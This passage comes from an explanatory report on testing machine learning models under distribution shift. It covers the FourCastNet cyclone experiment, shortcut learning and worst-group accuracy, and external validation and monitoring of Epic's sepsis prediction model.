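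| A subgroup | All patients over 80 | Kinds of patient missing from the training data |
| A range of values | All patients with a large amount of fluid in the lungs | Cases more extreme than any in training |

A model may score low on the withheld cases because it has never seen such cases, because it had too little training data, or because the cases are hard for any model. Comparison models help to separate these explanations. A model trained on other cases of the withheld kind shows how hard such cases are when the training data includes similar ones. A model trained with the same number of cases removed at random, as in a leakage audit, shows the effect of having less data.

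Retraining tests the developer's method rather than the finished model. Suppose a model trained on data from hospitals A and B does badly at hospital C. The finished model, trained on data from all three, may do just as badly at hospital D, but nobody has tested that. To test the finished model, the evaluator needs cases unlike anything in its training data, and must therefore know what those data contain.

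*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that handle images and text on objects likely to differ from their training data. Because the training data of many large models are secret, the researchers identified these objects indirectly. They used other models to score how well each object in a photograph matched its name, then selected objects with unusually weak matches, such as those that have little to do with the main scene. Ten leading models did notably worse on these objects than on ordinary ones. But an object can also match its name weakly because it is small or half hidden, so the drop may be partly due to difficulty rather than novelty.

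Besides diversity shift, which brings new kinds of input, Dimitriadis and colleagues describe correlation shift, where a feature that predicted the answer in training stops doing so or predicts the opposite. Suppose staff at the old hospital used the portable scanner mainly for patients with pneumonia, while staff at the new one use it for anyone who can't walk. The new images contain nothing unfamiliar, but traces of the scanner no longer indicate pneumonia. Withholding a region of inputs wouldn't test for this, so the evaluator needs the combinations that were rare in training: patients with pneumonia on the fixed scanner and patients without it on the portable one.

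For diversity shift, an evaluator can search for the most difficult region of the data and withhold it from training. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this with tables of numbers, using a program that looked for a connected region of inputs where a simple model trained on the rest predicted very poorly. They then compared their own model, which adds up smooth curves, with LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. They measured performance with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

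Across 22 datasets, the $R^2$ of their model fell by 0.25 less on average than LightGBM's. Their model's drop was smaller on 18 of the 22, but two datasets account for over 60% of the total difference, and the median difference is 0.12. Because the search was for hard regions, the drops don't indicate how much either model's $R^2$ would fall in ordinary use.

### The cyclone experiment

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran an unusually clear withheld-data test of whether a model can forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

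Researchers used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast several days. They trained it on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa); stronger storms have lower pressure. They prepared five training sets.

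| Training set | What the researchers removed |
| --- | --- |
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in that region |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in that region |

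The researchers trained five models on each of five training sets, 25 in all, from different random starting values. Training each model took about a week on four graphics processors. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which corresponds roughly to Category 5, the strongest class. Every model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

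The models trained on the full set forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, although they tended to underestimate it. The models trained with a random 25% of the data removed did about as well, so the smaller training set wasn't the problem.

The models trained without strong tropical cyclones failed to forecast them. When a forecast began before the storm became strong, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of the training data, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the storm was already strong at the start, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, none of their forecasts fell below 980 hPa in five days, while almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full data, or on data with random removals, fell below 970 hPa. Anyone relying on a model trained without strong cyclones would have prepared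 for a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

The usual scores did not reveal the problem either. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global and tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

FourCastNet did better with strong storms that it had seen only in other regions. The models trained without strong cyclones from either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic predicted that every test storm in the excluded region would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the full models. The remaining gap could be due to the region or to having fewer strong storms to learn from, since the western Pacific accounts for about half of the samples with strong cyclones. Removing the same number of strong-cyclone samples at random from all regions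 would distinguish between these explanations.

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained pressures as low as those of the test storms, but they came from storms outside the tropics. Those storms didn't help the model with the test storms, probably because different physical processes drive them, and their low pressure often comes with light winds. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a case is out of distribution by checking one variable at a time.

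Sun and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts kept the known balance between wind and pressure found in real cyclones. The forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre, but models trained on the full data did so about as much as those trained without strong cyclones, so the violation doesn't explain why only the latter failed.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI weather models because those models learn in a similar way, but call this speculation. The result also doesn't show that AI forecasts of actual cyclones are poor, since most models have strong cyclones in their training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a newer system, WeatherNext Cyclones, gained a day or more of lead time over leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025. *Can AI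 Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other AI models on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones improved forecasts in several respects.

Neither of these studies withheld strong storms from training, so their results support claims about storms like those of the past. The FourCastNet experiment instead tested the model on storms stronger than any in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* suggests that the concern isn't limited to cyclones.

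### Underspecification and shortcuts

A model's held-out score may not determine how it behaves on data from other distributions, even when the training data stay the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe how models with equal held-out accuracy can behave differently when the data distribution shifts.

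A model's accuracy can vary more between training runs when it is tested on data from another distribution. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 128 examples from the SNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Over three runs, the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0% ± 0.1 on held-out SNLI cases but 60.7% ± 5.8 on SciTail, a dataset drawn from science questions. For the smaller OPT-6.7B, the spread grew from 1.3 points on SNLI to 13.3 on SciTail. Evaluators should therefore test several runs when assessing a training method, and the exact version on sale when assessing a product.

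Shortcuts can make such differences much larger. Suppose an evaluator tests two classifiers on 1,000 held-out radiographs. Classifier A relies on the lungs, and classifier B relies mainly on traces of the portable scanner.

| Group | Cases | A gets right | B gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill, portable scanner | 150 | 135 (90%) | 147 (98%) |
| Ill, fixed scanner | 50 | 45 (90%) | 9 (18%) |
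| Healthy, portable scanner | 50 | 45 (90%) | 9 (18%) |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 750 | 675 (90%) | 735 (98%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

Models A and B are both 90% accurate overall. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is 90% for A and 18% for B. If a new hospital has the same share of ill patients but uses the portable scanner for half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones, A will still be 90% accurate there, but B will be only 58% accurate.

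This calculation assumes that each classifier's accuracy within a group stays the same. If $A_g(f)$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and $Q(g)$ is the share of target cases in that group, then

$$A_Q(f)=\sum_g Q(g)\,A_g(f)\ \ge\ \min_g A_g(f).$$

Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower limit on accuracy for any target distribution that mixes the same groups in different proportions. It provides no such limit if the target contains a new group, or if the evaluator missed the shortcut and grouped patients by age instead.

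Small groups also make the measure unreliable. If a classifier is 90% accurate in each of ten groups and the test has 50 cases per group, its lowest group score will average about 83%, because the evaluator reports the group whose score chance has lowered most.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender tested methods for removing shortcuts when few cases from the rare groups are available. They used little data with a very strong shortcut, which was also present in the tuning data. In earlier papers, researchers had often tuned the methods on data with plenty of rare-group cases, which made the methods look more practical than they are.

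A shortcut shared by the training and tuning data inflates the tuning score. Delzer and Bender also found that the scarcity of rare-group cases made the choice of models and settings unreliable. Suppose the tuning data contain only five ill patients from the fixed scanner, and one version of a classifier classifies 60% of such patients correctly while another classifies 80% correctly. On those five, the worse version would do at least as well as the better one about 36% of the time.

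Delzer and Bender report that methods based on explanations of a model's decisions generally worked better than the others, including a standard method that trains for the group on which the model performs worst. The most consistently effective method adds altered training images that break the link between the shortcut and the answer. Bender helped to develop that method, so a comparison by another team would be useful. Most of the methods also require a group label for each case, and the automatic labelling tool they tried had difficulty with complex features and very small groups.

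An evaluator needs to know how the developer chose the model's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. When they compared methods on seven collections of datasets under consistent conditions, carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised methods of the time. If a developer chooses settings using labelled cases from the target distribution, those cases are tuning data, and a hospital without such labels couldn't expect the same result.

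### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

Models that are more accurate on data from their training distribution are often more accurate on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between the two accuracies across many models. It held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite and wildlife photographs, and for an artificial task on the position of objects. It also held across different architectures, settings, training times and amounts of training data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

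If the relation is linear, the target accuracy of a model $f$ is roughly

$$A_Q(f)\approx\alpha+\beta A_P(f).$$

Suppose two older classifiers score 80% and 90% on the source data and 62% and 74% at a new hospital. The line through these points has slope $\beta=1.2$ and intercept $\alpha=-34$ points, so a new classifier that scores 85% on the source data should score about 68% at the hospital. The evaluator needs labelled target cases to fit the line and must assume that the new classifier follows it. Models can also fit the line well but generalise poorly, as in this example, where accuracy drops by 16 to 18 points.

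Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions that reverse the positive relation between source and target accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks to classify satellite images, using training data in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the correct label. When they also gave each image a wrong label with a probability of 0.5 and let the networks fit every label, networks with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Without the wrong labels, the relation was positive despite the shortcut. It was weaker but still positive when networks didn't fit all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early.

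To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of that image. Each detail matters little on the source, but a shift that changes many of them at once can outweigh the genuine signal. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and answer according to whether the total is positive. Suppose that:

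- the classifier uses $k$ irrelevant features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size;
- the shift changes only irrelevant features, and on average lowers the total by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight;
- the change in each feature varies independently, with a spread of at most $\sigma$;
- no case has a total above $C$, and $C\le k\tau\gamma$.

For a case with a positive total, the probability that the shift reverses the answer is then at least

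$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=10$, this minimum is 12% for 25 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100. In the researchers' simulations, adding more training data with some wrong labels raised accuracy on the source distribution but lowered it on the target distribution.

The satellite experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but its 50% label error rate is far higher than in most carefully made datasets, so it doesn't show that reversals are common. An evaluator can check for the conditions that led to the reversal by relabelling a sample of the training data and asking the developer whether the model fits its training labels perfectly.

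Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question whether the tests behind the relation are suitable for detecting shortcuts. If a shift makes a shortcut harmful, models that rely on it more should be more accurate on the source data and less accurate on the target data. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance, and show that source and target accuracy shouldn't have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show one, so they conclude that these benchmarks are "misspecified", meaning they leave out the changes they should be testing.

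Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses lung images to illustrate the problem. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis. A test at a second hospital won't expose this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes. The classifier would do well at both hospitals and appear to generalise.

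Averages can hide the problem even when a test does contain harmful changes. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD tests for subsets on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). Some of these subsets made up over half of the test. For example, as source accuracy rises, target accuracy might rise from 60% to 80% on one half of a test and fall from 50% to 40% on the other. The average would still rise from 55% to 60%. Evaluators who search for such subsets should confirm the pattern on models not used in the search, because searching many subsets can turn up a pattern by chance.

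The evidence on both sides is compatible. If a hospital differs from the source much as a shifted test did on which the linear relation held, choosing the model with the higher source accuracy is reasonable. But the relation isn't evidence that the model ignores shortcuts. A straight line also doesn't always mean that the test is badly designed, since it could appear if none of the tested models uses the shortcut. An evaluator can check by adding a model deliberately trained to rely on the shortcut. If that model also falls on the line, the test can't detect reliance on the shortcut.

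### Does success on one shifted test predict success on another?

Developers often report results from a single out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Boglioni and colleagues investigated how much one such result indicates about performance on other OOD tests by testing models on eight datasets of sentence pairs. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model from each of two families after training on the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50%.

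| Test collection | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

An evaluator who used only SciTail would prefer OPT by 16 points, while one who used only PAWS would prefer OLMo2 by 20.

Scores on different OOD tests can still rise together during training simply because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues removed this common cause by calculating partial correlations:

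1. Save the model at several points during training, and measure its accuracy on the source test and on each OOD test.
2. For each OOD test, fit a curve that predicts accuracy on that test from accuracy on the source.
3. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy at each point.
4. Calculate the correlation between these differences for each pair of OOD tests.

Suppose a saved model scores 80% on the source, and the curves predict 65% on one OOD test and 60% on another. If it scores 70% and 56%, the differences are +5 and −4 percentage points. A positive partial correlation means a model that does better than predicted on one test tends to do so on the other.

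The researchers found no general pattern, so unexpected success on one OOD test did not reliably predict success on another. The same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models didn't show stronger correlations, and changing the training data from SNLI to MNLI produced no clear trend.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT scored close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and when a model is more or less guessing, changes in its score mean little. The study also covers only one task and two model families, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test datasets in their original training. It compares stages of training rather than finished products, so it doesn't rule out that OOD tests agree more closely when evaluators compare very different models. The accuracy table still shows that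 a single OOD test can be misleading.

### What a set of shifted tests must contain

A claim about a named target has to start from the differences between that target and the training data. Suppose the developer of the X-ray classifier wants to sell it to a hospital that has older patients and a different scanner, and that uses portable machines more widely. A set of shifted tests would need to meet these requirements before it could support a claim of, say, 85% accuracy there:

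- It covers each known difference, including ill patients without the traces of the portable scanner and healthy patients with them.
- It includes the combinations that the hospital will have, such as older patients on the new scanner, because a model that copes with each change separately may fail when they occur together.
- It has enough cases in every important group to estimate accuracy there, and the evaluator reports each group separately.
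- It includes a comparison model that ought to fail, such as one that relies on the scanner, to show that the tests can detect the failure.
- The developer chose the model and its settings without using the test cases.

As the identifiability result implies, the claim would still depend on an assumption, here that the hospital doesn't differ in any other important way.

For a claim about hospitals in general, the number of hospitals tested matters as well as the number of radiographs. Suppose the evaluator withholds each of five hospitals in turn, and the accuracies are 91%, 88%, 90%, 79% and 87%, each measured on thousands of images. The mean is 87% and the standard deviation is 4.7 points. If the five hospitals are a random sample and accuracy across hospitals follows a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for the next hospital's accuracy is about 73% to 100%. More images from the same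 five hospitals would hardly narrow this range.

No set of tests can support the claim that a model "generalises well" unless the claim specifies which populations it covers. Any model that makes mistakes has an accuracy of 0% on a population made up only of the cases it gets wrong. That population is artificial, but models with good average scores also failed on a real one, the strong cyclones. The developer could instead claim that the classifier was at least 79% accurate at each of five withheld hospitals, and list the patients, scanners and years that the tests covered.

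## External validation and monitoring in real use

External validation tests a finished model on cases from a place, period or population whose data the developer did not use to build it. It differs from withholding a hospital from the training data, which tests the developer's method on records the developer already has. External validation is roughly the medical equivalent of a bank's outcomes analysis, and it has six steps.

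1. Freeze the model. The evaluator records the version, the threshold and any local settings, and nobody changes them until the study ends.
2. Define the population and the outcome. For a model that predicts an illness, this includes who counts as ill, when the illness began and which scores came early enough to count as predictions.
3. Collect the cases. The safest choice is every patient who arrives in a set period, because hand-picked patients tend to be the clear ones.
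4. Compare discrimination and calibration with the developer's figures. Discrimination is how well the scores separate ill patients from the rest, usually measured by the AUC.
5. Examine subgroups, such as older patients or those on a particular ward.
6. Explain any gap by changing one thing at a time. For example, the evaluator can test the model on the same patients again, using the developer's definition of the illness. If the gap closes, the definition caused it.

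### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The first version was a logistic regression. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted.

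*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) but still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

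University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and gave no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

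Epic disputed the study. Jercich quotes the company's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases. Raising the threshold also couldn't have raised the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

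Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This number comes from the study, which found that the model had flagged that many patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases and one in every 38 stays with an alert.

MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic also cited a preprint from Colorado, in which the model was more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score (AUC 0.73 versus 0.62). But the model reached its threshold a median of seven hours after staff had taken blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis.

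*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults that kept the model and hospital the same and varied only the timing of the scores. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers think some of the inputs may reveal clinicians' own suspicions, as a record of antibiotics would in the invented pneumonia model.

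The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours and a median warning time of zero minutes. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

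Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the results of such studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The average AUC for the sepsis model was 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The article also includes Epic's reply that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

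### Version 2 of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site.

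| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic seems to have largely fixed the timing problem (second row). The last row is included because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, because they had no usable score. If a hospital counted them as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan would be 42% instead of 60%.

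The AUC also depends on the definition of sepsis and on which patients the test includes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 consensus definition and 0.85 under the CDC's. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

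Evaluators also have to choose whether to judge the model once per hospital stay or every time it produces a score. Suppose a patient's score triggers an alert on Monday and another on Friday, two hours before sepsis begins. A per-stay analysis counts this as one success, although staff received one false alarm and one useful warning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 both ways on 31,951 stays, without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

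Tuttle and colleagues' preprint may underestimate how well the model performs at other hospitals. Wong and colleagues also analysed single predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Besides the lack of tuning, one likely reason for the difference is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which excludes any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being most common early in a stay. But both studies found that only 2–4% of alerts were correct over these short periods. A hospital can reasonably expect version 2 to rank its patients better than version 1 did, but most alerts will still be false.

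### How often researchers validate models externally

Several teams have validated Epic's model, but most medical models get far less scrutiny. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine learning articles published from 2010 to 2023 and found external validation in 3.7% of them. In one journal, 3 of 322 articles included it. External validation is becoming more common, and 232 of the 239 articles that included it came from the last five years.

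The 3.7% figure comes from a search of titles, abstracts and keywords, so it misses articles that mention external validation only in the main text and includes some that mention it without having done it. The first group is probably larger, which would make the true share higher than 3.7%. But the share would have to be many times higher for external validation to be normal practice.

Without external validation, a large loss of performance can go unnoticed. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues cite a chest X-ray classifier for COVID-19 that lost 30 points of AUC when researchers moved it from one open-source dataset to another. A shortcut could cause such a loss. For example, if the COVID-19 X-rays came from one collection and the rest from another, the classifier could learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease.

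The drop doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut, because milder cases or different labels would also lower the AUC. An evaluator can test for a shortcut by covering the lungs in every image and running the classifier again. If the classifier still separates the two groups well, it must be using something other than the lungs.

### One general validation or many local ones

The results for version 2 are a strong argument against relying on a single large validation, even though one would spare each hospital the work. Michigan's model needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own records, so the study tested four different models. Its results are evidence about Epic's tuning method, but a fifth hospital would get a model that nobody has tested.

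A small local test can reveal large gaps between a model's reported accuracy and its performance at a particular site. Sanayei and colleagues tested chest X-ray classifiers on 410 images from a community hospital group in Ontario. One developer had reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93% for telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones. The local results differed from these figures by 20.7% in sensitivity and 10.5% in specificity. For critical findings, the gap in sensitivity was 43.4%. The researchers estimated that a local test needs at least about 400 images, or 1% of the X-rays the site takes in a year.

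The main objections are that hospitals lack the staff for such tests and see too few cases. According to sample-size calculations by Sanayei and colleagues, a hospital that expects a sensitivity of 95% needs 68 abnormal images to confirm that it exceeds 85%. These are easy to collect when half of all X-rays are abnormal, but the numbers rise steeply for less sensitive models and rarer conditions. The hypothetical pneumonia classifier has a sensitivity of 60%, and a hospital would need 639 cases of pneumonia to confirm that it exceeds 55%, or about 8,000 X-rays at a prevalence of 8%.

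Some hospitals will never have that many cases. The study at Mass General Brigham included two critical access hospitals, a US category of small and mostly rural hospitals. Under the Medicare-based definition, they had a combined 19 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. With 19 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

A small test can still detect a serious failure. Suppose the hospital accepts the model if it catches at least 7 of the 19 cases. A model with a true sensitivity of 60% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 10% would fail more than 99% of the time. Small hospitals can therefore take precise estimates from large studies and use a local test to check for serious failures. They can also pool cases with neighbouring hospitals that use the same version of the model.

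Hospitals can make local tests cheaper by selecting rare and difficult cases, as Sanayei and colleagues did for part of their dataset. Such a sample can show whether the model misses dangerous conditions, but, like a balanced dataset, it can't show what share of alerts will be false.

### Monitoring a model in use

After a hospital starts using a model, its patients, equipment and routines keep changing. Changes in the inputs or alerts are the easiest to notice because detecting them doesn't require diagnosing patients. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from Epic's first model jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Such a jump is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model has become less accurate, since more of the remaining patients may really have been in danger.

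To check calibration, the hospital compares the number of cases the model predicts with the number that occur. If the model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 3%, it predicts 30 cases, and chance alone would usually produce between 19 and 41. A month with 36 cases is no reason to act, but one with 50 is. A hospital that tracks only the AUC could miss poor calibration. If every patient's risk doubled, the model could still rank them correctly while understating all the risks by half. Dutta and colleagues tracked the AUC week by week and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

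Both checks on performance need outcomes, which may be recorded late or never. The delay is a few days for a model that predicts sepsis but can be years for one that predicts cancer. Missing outcomes are harder to deal with when the model influences who gets tested. Of every 1,000 patients, the invented X-ray classifier flags 48 of the 80 who have pneumonia and 48 of the 920 who don't. Suppose doctors order a CT scan only for flagged patients, and nobody ever diagnoses the 32 cases the classifier missed. The records will then contain only the 48 cases it flagged, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 60%.

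The hospital can correct this by also scanning a random sample of the unflagged patients. If it scanned 200 of them, it would find about 7 cases of pneumonia, which would imply about 32 among all 904. These scans cost money and expose patients to radiation with little benefit to them, so a hospital may prefer to follow up the sample in other ways, such as checking who returns with pneumonia within two weeks.

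### Predictions that change the outcome

A warning model is meant to change what happens to patients, which makes its accuracy hard to judge afterwards. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acts on the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others develop sepsis. If doctors do act on them, early treatment prevents 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Alerts hidden | Doctors act on alerts |
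| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Sepsis among the other 900 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Share of alerts followed by sepsis | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 90% |

Every measure of the model's performance has got worse, although the model hasn't changed and 30 people have avoided sepsis. Anyone checking calibration would conclude that it overestimates the risk fourfold. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version would predict a risk of only 10% for such patients. It might then stop flagging them, and a similar group would have 30 more cases of sepsis.

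Alerts can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if their organs are failing and a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, because the alerts were live during their study.

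Wong and colleagues point out, as reassurance, that the rate of sepsis didn't change significantly after version 2 arrived and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. The stable rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the rate would also stay the same if the alerts prevented some real cases and added a similar number of false ones. Running the model silently, as the teams at Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, avoids both effects. Wong and colleagues couldn't do this because their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

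### What a randomised trial adds

A silent test measures accuracy, but not whether patients benefit from the alerts. An accurate model will have no effect if doctors ignore it or have already started treatment, and a mediocre one may help if it prompts nurses to check on patients they would otherwise have left alone. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or wards to get the alerts or not, then compare outcomes in the two groups. In the worked example, the group with alerts would have 20 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients and the group without would have 50. If the model also runs silently in the group without alerts, the researchers can estimate its accuracy there without the alerts distorting the result.

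Trials of this kind need many patients. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, about 10% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. Suppose alerts could cut these deaths by a fifth. The trial couldn't just compare deaths among patients labelled with sepsis, because the alerts affect who gets the label. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference among all patients, it would need about 240,000 hospital visits in each group, more than the four systems contributed in total. Comparing only the patients in each group whose scores reach the threshold would require far fewer visits. This comparison is fair as long as it includes everyone from the first time they reach the threshold, before any alert could have affected their care.

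*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several ways a trial of AI can go wrong even when the randomisation is sound. People in the control group may use an AI system on their own. What one group learns may also spread to the other, as when a doctor who gets alerts for some patients becomes quicker to suspect sepsis in all of them. Researchers can limit this spread by randomising whole wards or hospitals, but they then need more patients. The supplier may also update the model during the trial, so the guidelines advise using the same version throughout.

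The guidelines also set a stricter standard of proof than most medical trials use. A new causal claim is accepted only if chance would produce so large an effect less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. This raises the number of participants needed by about 70%. The stricter standard makes a false claim of benefit less likely, but it also makes trials harder to afford, so hospitals may not run any.

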